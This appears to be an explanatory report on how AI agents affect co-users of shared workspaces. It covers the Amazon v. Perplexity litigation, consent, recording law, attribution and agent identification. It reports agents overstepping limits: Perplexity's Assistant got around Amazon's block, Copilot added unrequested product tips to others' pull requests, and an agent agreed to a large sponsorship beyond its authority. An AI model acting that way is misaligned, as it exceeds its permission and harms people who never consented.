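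Amazon wants agents in its store to identify themselves. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the software. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice that September and sued in November.

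Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986. The Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. Amazon also used a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the full case. It barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected, according to Mondaq. Amazon's customers had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Chesney thought this probably didn't matter because Amazon itself had refused access.

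She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a site where people could manage several social media accounts together. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told it to stop and blocked it, but Power Ventures got around the block. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had refused. It compared Power Ventures to someone who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can keep him out even if the friend still wants him to open the box.

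That comparison fits most shared workspaces well. Ana can give an agent her key to the folder, but her employer still controls the building.

Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit put Chesney's order on hold before it took effect. The court cancelled the order on 4 August. The judges agreed with Perplexity that only its users accessed Amazon's servers, because Perplexity's servers communicated with the customer's computer and only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon. The Assistant itself couldn't have broken the law, because the Act applies to people and the judges considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that they distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had sent messages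 directly on Facebook's site.

In the safe deposit box analogy, the judges thought the friend had gone to the bank and opened the box herself while Perplexity advised her over the phone.

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's concern that a ruling for Amazon could expose users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity get into Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers both lawsuits and prosecutions, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The digital rights group EFF, which had urged the court to see Perplexity's Assistant as the users' tool, welcomed the decision because large companies often use the Act to threaten people who make useful software.

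This is a sensible way to read a law against hacking, but it is a poor guide to who should pay for damage. The customer chose the goal and supplied the browser, while Perplexity's servers determined the clicks. If the browser had run on Perplexity's servers, Perplexity might have counted as the one accessing Amazon, even though the clicks would have been the same. A person whose booking disappears suffers the same harm wherever the browser runs.

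### What the ruling left open

The court didn't decide that a user's permission is enough, though many people will probably take the decision to mean that. It found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists other questions the court didn't decide, including whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the Act requires, whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as accessing the site. The court was also judging only whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence available before a trial.

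On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are entitled to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" and are best placed to do so (MLex, 2026). The Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August decision therefore stands, and the case continues in the lower court.

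Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says something Perplexity told the judges was inconsistent with what its servers did. That could matter a good deal, since the August decision depended on what those servers did.

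Amazon had also just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who tried to use Muse saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn had little success using the anti-hacking law against hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray note. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for users.

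This might be bad for those users, because if the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, the customer may also be the one who breaks its terms. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could sue them. He worries that if websites can ban whatever they like in their terms, ordinary people could get into legal trouble without knowing it. But it also seems odd to him for the law to ignore Amazon's clear refusal.

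Amazon's reasons for refusing were not very strong. Its evidence of harm included the possibility that the Assistant might choose a worse product or price, which would mostly harm the customer, and Perplexity says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising. A gym that bans agents so that they can't remove people from its waiting lists has a much better reason. Owners therefore have the strongest case for refusing an agent when it could harm other people in the workspace, but little of the evidence before the Ninth Circuit concerned that kind of harm.

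American hacking law also gives Ana's colleagues very little protection. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to open information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. Ana was allowed to open every file in the folder.

### A typo fix that came with a product tip

In March 2026, a colleague of Melbourne software developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's Copilot to fix a typo in Manson's pull request. Copilot fixed the typo and also added a line recommending that people start Copilot tasks with Raycast, another company's productivity app.

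Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that the same text appeared in more than 11,000 pull requests. heise online's *Advertisement or tip?* cites the technology site Neowin, which found tips for various products in 1.5 million pull requests. The second figure doesn't show how many people were in Manson's position, because GitHub had intended the tips for pull requests that Copilot wrote from start to finish, and anyone who asked for one of those had at least chosen to use Copilot.

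GitHub removed the tips after developers complained. Tim Rogers of the Copilot team admitted they were deliberate and called them "the wrong judgement call". Martin Woodward, a GitHub vice president, later told reporters that GitHub did not plan to include advertisements and blamed a "programming logic issue" for putting a tip in the wrong place. Both explanations could be true, since GitHub may have added the tips on purpose but put them in other people's pull requests by accident. Raycast's developers denied having an advertising deal with Microsoft, GitHub's owner, according to Windows Latest.

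Manson's colleague had agreed to a spelling correction. GitHub had built both the agent and the workspace, so the platform had clearly consented. But nobody had asked Manson, whose pull request now included a line that seemed to recommend a product. The harm was tiny, because anyone could delete the line in seconds. The line still annoyed many people, which suggests that co-users care about being asked even when they lose almost nothing.

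GitHub had made the problem more likely with a change on 24 March. Until then, if someone asked Copilot to improve an existing pull request, it opened a second one on top of the first, and the original stayed the same until somebody accepted the changes. After that date, Copilot could edit the original directly. This is more convenient for the person who asks for the changes, but it removes the author's chance to refuse them first.

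GitHub made a similar mistake with workspace owners that summer. From 20 July, turning on its Code Quality feature also made Copilot review every pull request to a repository's main branch. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the change in August, including for repositories already affected. An owner who agrees to one automated feature hasn't agreed to everything the platform bundles with it.

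### Wikipedia's approval process for bots

Wikipedia had to deal with automated editing long before language models. Almost anyone can edit an article on the English Wikipedia without asking, but someone who wants to run a bot normally needs approval first. The operator describes what the bot will do and how often it will edit, and other editors can object or ask questions. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, which is made up of experienced volunteers, can then allow a limited trial, often of a few dozen edits. People check the results before the group approves the full task.

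The bot has to use its own account, and its operator remains responsible for its edits and for repairing any damage. Approval covers only the task described, so a bot approved to repair broken links can't rewrite introductions. If it malfunctions, an administrator can block it without settling who was at fault.

On Wikipedia, the community consents to bot edits on behalf of an article's editors, because asking everyone who has worked on the article would be impossible and no editor owns it. Individual editors can still add a tag to a page to keep bots away, and many bots are written to respect it. The rules are strict only for bots that affect other people's work, so operators can generally run a bot on their own user pages without approval if it isn't disruptive.

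The approval process suits bots that do one thing thousands of times. If five volunteers each spend an hour on a request and the bot then makes 10,000 edits, the approval takes 1.8 seconds of volunteer time per edit. Spending the same five hours on one tidying job would cost $300 to save Ana an hour. The process also suits software that behaves the same way after the trial as during it. General-purpose agents may take on a new task every hour, so a trial of one task shows little about how they will handle the next.

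### Projects that ban agents or admit them on conditions

Some open-source projects have banned contributions made with AI tools. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, did so in 2024 because its council was concerned about copyright, quality and the ethics of the AI industry. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a similar rule in 2025, mainly because contributors have to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and it was unclear whether they could do that for a model's output.

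LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, allows contributors to use AI but requires a human in the loop. Contributors must read everything the AI wrote before asking others to read it, and be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not post in the project's spaces without a person's approval. LLVM's reasoning is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. A similar requirement at Matplotlib led to its dispute with MJ Rathbun.

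The terminal program Ghostty instead uses Vouch, a system that its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released in early 2026. Vouch lets a project accept contributions only from people whom a trusted person has vouched for. Newcomers have to introduce themselves before they can submit code.

| Community | What it approves | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Each bot's task, after a trial | An administrator can block the bot |
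| Gentoo | No AI-assisted contributions | The project can reject the work |
| LLVM | Contributions that a person has read and can explain | Reviewers can decline to look further |
| Ghostty | The person, once someone vouches for them | The project turns the contribution away |

Under all of these rules, the person who wants to use the agent has to do the asking. Without them, a maintainer has to read a submission to find out whether it is worth reading.

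A ban excludes good work along with bad, including work by people who rely on AI tools because they have a disability or don't write English well. Vouching doesn't have that problem, but it makes it harder for strangers to contribute, and many maintainers started as strangers. It also approves the person, not the software, so someone who earned trust by writing careful code could later hand the account to an agent, and the project's list of trusted contributors wouldn't change.

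LLVM's rule seems the best of these for most projects, because it deals directly with the waste of reviewers' time and leaves people free to choose their tools. But it relies on contributors to be honest about whether they have read what they submit.

### When an agent reads or records other people

Learning what someone said is a different intrusion from changing their work, and the law often requires consent for it where it wouldn't for a change. Someone can restore a paragraph that an agent deletes, but a colleague can't take back a comment about a medical problem once the agent has recorded it.

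Ana's consent is generally enough for her agent to read her inbox under the US Stored Communications Act, which lets users of a message service authorise access to messages sent to them. The sender may dislike this, and Ana may have promised to keep something confidential, but she hasn't broken into anybody's account. It would be different if her agent found a colleague's password and read his inbox.

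Under US federal law, one participant's consent is generally enough to record a live conversation, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort. About a dozen states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. California, for example, requires it for confidential communications and lets each victim sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater. Suppose Ana's agent records a confidential meeting of six people there, and only Ana agreed to the recording. If a court counted one violation for each of the other five, she could owe $25,000.

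These laws require the co-user's own consent, which neither Ana nor her employer can give for them. People can consent without signing anything. Someone who hears an announcement that software is recording the meeting and keeps talking has probably consented, though that consent may be rather weak if the meeting is with their boss.

Several lawsuits concern AI notetakers, which join video calls and write up what people say. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai in a federal court in California. He had no Otter account, but says he joined a Zoom call with Otter's notetaker on it. He alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used such recordings to train its software. Otter tells its account holders to get any permission they need from others, which in effect leaves one person to get everyone else's consent. In a case filed in Illinois that December, Katelin Cruz alleges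 that another notetaker, Fireflies.AI, made a voiceprint of her, although she had never signed up for the service. Illinois law requires companies to get a written release before collecting voiceprints.

A notetaker's maker can argue that it supplies a tool and that the user does the recording, much as Perplexity argued about Comet. California courts have split on this argument in cases about other software. Some have treated the supplier as an extension of the participant who uses the software, like the manufacturer of a tape recorder. Others have asked whether the supplier is *capable* of using the conversation for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge took the second approach and let a case about Google's call-centre AI go ahead.

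The second approach is more convincing for notetakers. A tape recorder's manufacturer never hears the tape, but a company that trains its models on people's meetings gets something from the participants that the host had no right to give away. By that reasoning, an agent could be Ana's tool when it deletes a file but its maker's tool when it keeps a recording.

European law depends less on consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis for handling people's data, but consent is only one of six. Regulators generally distrust consent that employees give their employers, because employees may not feel free to refuse. An employer might rely instead on its "legitimate interests", if those outweigh the effect on its staff, but it would still have to tell them what it was doing. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity. That would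 cover Ana having an agent sort her family photographs, but not having it tidy a folder at work. National laws can be stricter. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation can be a crime.

### Agreeing once or agreeing each time

Apart from recording, most shared workspaces rely on general consent. People who join accept that other members will change things, and don't expect to be asked before every edit. Supporters of this approach would extend it to agents. A team could agree once that its members may use agents, perhaps with a few conditions, and anyone who joined later would accept those terms.

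The main advantage is that work can continue. If everyone has to agree to each task, any one person can stop it, and the chance of that happening grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose each co-user refuses, or forgets to reply, 5 percent of the time. Ana would get agreement from all three of her colleagues about 86 percent of the time, but with 30 colleagues that would fall to about 21 percent.

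General consent given after a proper discussion at the start may also mean more than weekly approval, because people stop reading a request they get every week.

One argument for asking each time is that people may not have had agents in mind when they joined. Ana's colleagues gave her access because they trusted her to recognise a live draft. Consent to "agents" in general is also vague, since it could cover one that fixes spelling or one that reorganises 40 folders overnight. And many people can't realistically refuse, because an employee who objects to the team's policy can hardly stop using the shared folder.

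Besides getting permission, asking can reveal which files are still in use. If Ana had written, "My agent is going to delete duplicates this afternoon, is anyone still using anything in there?", her colleagues could have told her about the drafts. They knew better than she did which files were live, and much better than the agent. If the message took each of them a minute, it would have cost $3. Assuming it reliably prevented the accident, it would be worth sending whenever the risk was above one in 2,387. Having Ana read a list costs more, and she might miss drafts that look like duplicates to her.

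Ana could get some of this benefit with less effort by announcing the job a day ahead and going ahead unless someone objected. Her colleagues could also mark any files they wanted agents to leave alone, as Wikipedia's editors can. This treats silence as agreement, which seems acceptable when people can reverse the changes, but not when the agent permanently deletes the work of a colleague who is on holiday.

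Neither approach protects the client, because consent can protect only people who are asked for it. The client isn't a member of the folder, so nobody would ask it to approve a general policy or a single job. The same is true of the stranger on the gym's waiting list and the drivers who had booked cars through PocketOS's customers.

### What would decide between them

The disagreement is partly factual, and the most useful fact to collect is how often people refuse when asked. If a team's members agree to 99 requests in 100, a general policy gets nearly the same results as asking each time, with much less effort. But it would override many real objections if they refuse one request in five. Their reasons for refusing also matter. Someone who says "That draft is still live" is giving information that would prevent an accident, while someone who says "I don't like AI" is objecting to the policy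 itself, which one discussion could settle.

An employer could test this fairly easily by having half its teams ask before each job that touches other people's files and the other half rely on a general policy with a right to opt out, then comparing accidents, time spent and refusals. Accidents may be too rare to compare, but differences in time and refusals would show up within weeks.

Experiments wouldn't settle the part of the disagreement about rights, because someone may object to an agent reading their messages even if it never makes a mistake.

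General consent seems good enough when an agent makes changes that members already make by hand and that anyone can reverse. It is much weaker for permanent deletion, messages in a colleague's name and recordings. Asking each time is worth the trouble in these cases because a mistake has lasting effects on someone who never agreed.

People who agree to a colleague's use of an agent haven't agreed to bear the losses its mistakes cause. English courts rarely treat knowing about a risk as giving up a claim; they look for something closer to a decision to accept the risk without compensation. If Ana's colleagues had told her that agents were fine, they could still expect her to keep a copy. If she had used one despite her employer's ban, her colleagues could more easily show that she was careless, and she might lose her job.

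## Can co-users tell that an agent acted, and whose it was?

A colleague who finds a draft missing from the project folder can't object to Ana's agent, or ask for its log, if he doesn't know an agent was involved. He may assume that Ana deleted the draft on purpose or that he misplaced it himself. If he works out that software deleted it, he still has to find someone who can stop the software and repair the damage.

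He therefore needs to know that an agent acted and who is responsible for it. If he knows an agent acted, he can look for similar mistakes, because software that mistook one draft for a duplicate may have done the same elsewhere. This also matters for a claim against the agent's maker. But in the first hour it is more useful to know that the agent was Ana's, since she can stop the job and look up what else it deleted.

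### A commit with half the information

Suppose the folder is a code repository, and the record of the deletion looks like this:

```
Author: tidy-helper <tidy-helper@example.com>

    Remove duplicate drafts

    Co-authored-by: Claude <claude@example.com>
```

The last line is a commit trailer, a line at the end of a change's description that records who or what helped to make it. It suggests that an agent was involved, but nothing in the record leads to Ana. If the agent had used her account with the trailer switched off, the record would look like this:

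```
Author: Ana <ana@example.com>

    Remove duplicate drafts
```

If a commit listed only Ana as the author, her colleagues would know whom to ask but would have no reason to suspect an agent. If it also named Claude in the trailer, they could see both that an agent was involved and whose it was. People dealing with MJ Rathbun could see that it was an agent but not who ran it. Accidents in offices will more often leave a record that identifies the person but not the agent, because staff usually work through named accounts.

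Neither the author name on a Git commit nor a cryptographic signature proves who made the commit. Git accepts whatever name and email address someone types into its settings, so a stranger could make a commit that appears to be Ana's. Ana can add a signature that others can check, but it shows only that someone or something used her key, and an agent on her laptop may be able to use it.

### How trailers go missing

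A trailer takes no effort to add, and anyone with a copy of the repository can read it, but it is also easy to remove. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Projects also often "squash" several commits into one when they merge a pull request. If Ana wrote four of the commits and her agent wrote the fifth, the combined commit may have no trailer, or one that seems to credit the agent with all five.

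Some projects require more than a trailer. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes PicoClaw, a project that requires every pull request to declare one of three levels of AI involvement, from "fully AI-generated" to "mostly human-written". Contributors therefore can't claim they forgot to declare. But the "mostly human-written" level covers both people who used AI for suggestions and people who didn't use it at all.

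The project behind Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers, asks agents to identify themselves in the title of a pull request "for expedited processing". That could mean a faster review or a faster rejection. It is unclear how often contributors follow such rules.

### Copilot's name on other people's work

Trailers can also appear where they don't belong. In March 2026, Microsoft added a setting to its code editor, VS Code, that credits Copilot as a co-author of commits containing AI-generated code, and left it off by default. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, Microsoft merged a change on 16 April, without a release note, that turned the setting on for everyone who hadn't chosen otherwise.

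The new default was the broadest option, which covered any use of AI, even accepting a line completion. Developers soon reported that VS Code was crediting Copilot on commits they had written without it, even when they had disabled the editor's AI features. Because VS Code added the trailer after the author had finished editing the message, many people found it only once it was in the project's history. VS Code also credited Copilot after one developer had discarded its suggested message and written a new one.

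Microsoft seems to have narrowed the setting first, since the default covered only Copilot's chat and agent features when heise tested version 1.118 for *WTF*. Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the April change, apologised and said that some customers expect such attribution. He also accepted that VS Code shouldn't credit AI with changes it hadn't made. Version 1.119 turned the setting off again, so the editor now adds the credit only if users ask for it, according to TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'*.

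A false credit can do harm. One developer quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company hadn't approved. A false credit is also harder to remove than to add. In 3GPP's *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, members of a project hosted by the mobile-network standards body tried to correct a single commit. Git calculates each commit's identifier partly from its message and the commit before it, so correcting an old message changes the identifier of every later commit. Everyone with a copy of the project then has to switch to the new history.

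The mistake in VS Code was to infer the credit from a setting that showed only that AI features were available, not whether they had been used. An agent that has just made a commit can record that fact accurately.

### Separate accounts for agents

An agent with its own account is harder to overlook. Copilot's cloud agent and Devin, another coding agent, open pull requests under dedicated bot accounts, according to *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026). The platform controls who can use such an account, so the account name is better evidence that an agent acted than a line of text that anyone can type. But the account identifies the software, so co-users still have to find out who set it to work.

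On 18 June 2026, GitHub made it easier to tell whose agent opened a pull request. A search for one person's pull requests now includes those that Copilot opened at that person's direction (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). The new pull request dashboard lists the author as the person "with Copilot" instead of Copilot alone. The search change applied first to the website and mobile app, and GitHub scheduled it for 16 July in the interfaces that other software uses.

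The same day, GitHub changed the release notes it generates when a project publishes a new version. Notes that would once have credited a feature to "@copilot" now credit it to, for example, "@monalisa with @copilot", according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

GitHub presented the changes as a convenience and a way for developers to get recognition. They also help anyone Copilot harms, because colleagues can see from the line crediting Ana that she is the person to ask about a bad feature. But a manager who counts Ana's pull requests will now count Copilot's as hers.

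The changes cover only GitHub's own agent. If another company's agent opens a pull request with Ana's access token, GitHub may list her as the author and not mention an agent. Although GitHub's terms make a human responsible for each machine account, other users can't necessarily see who that human is.

### What a browser sends to a website

Amazon wanted Perplexity to supply a user-agent string as identification. Websites already use these strings in a public file, robots.txt, to ask certain bots to stay away. For instance, a site can ask OpenAI's GPTBot not to copy its pages.

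The string proves very little because the program chooses what to send. An agent can send the same string as an ordinary browser, and a malicious program can call itself GPTBot. An accurate string is still useful to the website. The Melbourne gym, for example, could have used one to give agents a more limited booking page. But the string identifies software, not a person, and only the website receives it, so the customer who lost first place on the waiting list would never have seen it.

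### A signed permission slip

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way for an agent to prove whom it is working for. They build on OpenID Connect, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". In Ana's case, it would work like this:

1. Ana signs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for her to other services. It issues a *user ID token*, a signed record of who she is, just as it does for an ordinary login.
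2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the agent's maker does this automatically. An *agent ID token* gives the agent a unique identifier and can also list its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a *delegation token*, which authorises this agent to act for her. It refers to both of the other tokens and should include an expiry date or a way to cancel it. It can also set out the scope, such as permission to edit the project folder until 5 p.m.
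4. The agent presents its credentials to the company that stores the folder.
5. The storage company checks that the tokens are genuine and belong together. It then decides whether to allow what the agent is asking to do.

If the storage company keeps the tokens with its record of the deletion, the record will show that an agent acted, that Ana authorised it, and what she authorised it to do. She would find it hard to deny that the agent was hers, unless someone had stolen her login.

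The token would not have saved the drafts because, like any other permission to edit the folder, it would have let the agent change them. South and colleagues suggest that people describe the limits in plain language, have an AI model turn them into precise rules, and then check those rules. But somebody would still have to notice which files were still in use.

A token that lets others verify an agent's permissions could do more when the agent makes a deal. The law can hold someone to an agreement made by a representative who reasonably *appeared* to have authority, even if the representative had none. South and colleagues argue that verifiable permissions would reduce the need to judge by appearances. When Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship for 24,000 francs, a token with a spending limit of 500 francs would have shown the other side that the agent had no authority to agree.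 If the other side had ignored the limit, it would have had a weak case for making Heyneman pay.

With the extra security, Ana may have to sign in separately for each service her agent uses, as people do when they set up a new email program. The identity provider may also learn every service the agent visits. The provider can give her a different pseudonym for each service to make tracking harder, but this complicates the system. South and colleagues also discuss digital credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs.

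Even if an agent's credential is perfect, Ana's colleagues may not know her agent acted unless the storage company, which receives the credential, chooses to display "Ana's agent" in the folder's history. The company also has to stop agents from getting in without a credential. If Ana's agent can use the browser where she is already signed in, the history will show only her name.

Later work has focused on agents that delegate to other agents. Suppose Ana's agent asks a second agent to sort the files, and the second asks a third to delete the duplicates. Nagabhushanaradhya (2025) proposed a specification, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, that would let services check the whole chain. But *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no standard ready for ordinary use can trace such a chain back to the original person in a way that every service along it can verify. It also warns that companies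 that use existing login systems unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse its user's token or give it an overly broad key, either of which makes it harder to tell who did what.

### Identification numbers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues, proposes giving agents identifiers. An identifier could show only that some agent was involved, or it could point to a particular agent and link it to its user, developer and deployer. An "agent card" could hold further information about the agent.

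A few months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) developed the idea by comparing AI systems to aircraft. An airline needs to identify a particular Boeing 747, not just the model, because two aircraft of the same type can have different histories. Similarly, an ID would identify a particular *instance* of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. The case for IDs is strongest for AI systems that can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting real people.

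*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) considers how investigators could use IDs after something goes wrong. If an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, a shared ID could connect them to the original. An ID could also help someone stop the agent causing the trouble without shutting down every other agent running on the same model. South and colleagues built on this work by adding the user's signed permission.

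An ID is useful to a stranger only if there is somewhere to look it up. A registry could work like the one for car number plates, where a witness reads the number and an official can find the owner. It would have the same weaknesses, since people can copy someone else's number, let their details go out of date or drive without plates. An agent registry would also be harder to police than a car registry, because anyone with a computer can start an agent in minutes.

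| Method | Shows that an agent acted? | Shows who answers for it? | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Yes, if nobody removes it or adds it wrongly | Only if the commit also names the user | Anyone who can read the repository |
| Bot account | Yes | Only if the platform displays the user | Anyone who can see the account's work |
| User-agent string | Yes, if the software is honest | No | The website |
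| Signed delegation | Yes | Yes, unless someone stole the login | The service that checks it |
| Registered agent ID | Yes, if the ID is genuine | Yes, if the entry is accurate | Anyone with access to the registry |

### Finding agents that nobody labelled

Researchers don't know how many changes agents make without a label, since an unlabelled change looks like human work. Ghaleb examined 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset classed as human because of the accounts that submitted them. At a minimum, 334 of these, or 5 percent, had explicit signs of AI authorship, such as trailers and links to agent sessions. A program that was never given such signs rated 10.5 percent of the pull requests as more likely than not to come from an agent. Ghaleb treats that figure as an upper bound, but both counts could miss an agent that writes like a person.

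If software could reliably recognise agents' work, missing labels would matter much less. In Ghaleb's tests, the best version of the detector scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, though the sample had equal numbers of human and agent pull requests.

Agents write far less than half of the changes in most projects, though, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a detector catches 89 percent of agents' changes and wrongly flags 11 percent of people's. If agents made 59 of every 1,000 changes, the detector would correctly flag about 53 and wrongly flag about 104, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

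Horikawa and colleagues found much the same in practice. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories, used accounts and commit trailers to identify the ones made by five coding agents, and then hid these signs from the detectors. In the main test, agents had made 5.9 percent of the commits. The detector with the fewest false alarms caught about half of the agents' commits, but only 33.2 percent of the commits it flagged were by agents. For every 1,000 commits, it would correctly flag about 29, wrongly flag 59 and miss 30 made by agents.

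Horikawa and colleagues couldn't be sure that every commit they classed as human really was. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been commits by unlabelled agents, so the detectors may be somewhat better than they look.

The detectors mostly relied on how agents describe their work. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, one detector ranked Claude Code's commit above the human one only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A user who wanted to hide an agent could tell it to write short messages.

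Detectors also struggle with agents they weren't trained on. One trained only on other agents caught about five in every 1,000 of Claude Code's commits. A detector trained in June 2025 became much worse at recognising Copilot by May 2026 and then partly recovered, apparently because Copilot's standard phrases became less common for a while. Meanwhile, people's own commit messages have been getting longer.

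These tools are good enough to help a maintainer decide what to read first, but not to justify accusing anyone. A maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It added 8,770 lines across 95 files, and its commits had no agent's signature. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines of code. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't show who was right. The maintainer could reasonably refuse to review a change that size no matter who wrote it.

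### What Linux asks for now

The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, required labels on AI-assisted contributions and later dropped the requirement. Its first rule on AI tools arrived with Linux 7.0 in 2026, after a discussion at the 2025 maintainers' summit. The rule made a human accountable for every contribution and asked for an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message when AI had helped, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The line had to name the agent and the model version.

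By July some maintainers wanted to change the kernel's attribution rules. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a proposal by Christian Brauner to replace the model names with "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the trailers before accepting changes. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done, such as design, writing code or testing, which would be more informative to reviewers than a brand name. Another patch on the mailing list proposed removing the attribution section.

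The maintainers decided to remove the trailer. According to a report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post from October, they still wanted contributors to explain how they had made a change, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of changes) rather than in the permanent history. Posch's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reported the decision on 15 October, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) still described it as a proposal the next day. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer mentions the trailer.

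Still, the documentation allows only a human to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and that person takes full responsibility for it. An AI assistant that finds a bug may prepare a fix but must never send anything itself.

LPAR objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code is why. This is a good argument for keeping the trailer, because a researcher can count trailers in a history far more easily than explanations scattered across thousands of emails. But someone whose computer crashes because of a bad change mainly needs a person who will fix it, and the kernel project kept that part of the rule.

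### Standards and European law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and on Booth and colleagues' draft paper about agent identity by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury says the identity work may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing login and permission standards to agents.

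None of this is binding, but NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand from suppliers. The initiative could help Ana's colleagues if their employer buys software that follows those frameworks. It is less useful to a volunteer maintainer, because the first identity project leaves out agents sent by untrusted outsiders.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is binding and has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that those people are clearly told, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

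The article doesn't limit this protection to the system's user. If Ana's agent emails the client to explain the delay, the client should probably learn that an AI system wrote the email. The duty falls on the agent's maker and doesn't require disclosing that the agent is Ana's. The client would learn both facts from an email that mentions AI and comes from Ana's address, but might learn only that AI was involved if the address is unfamiliar.

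Article 50's disclosure rule would not have applied to the deleted drafts, because deleting a file isn't a conversation with anyone. The article also requires makers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, with exceptions such as help with routine editing. The mark is little help to a colleague who is just reading an email.

The article also requires some people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. This duty doesn't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Even if European law had covered the attack on Shambaugh, the agent's user could have argued that running the agent was a hobby.

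### Who might suffer from labels

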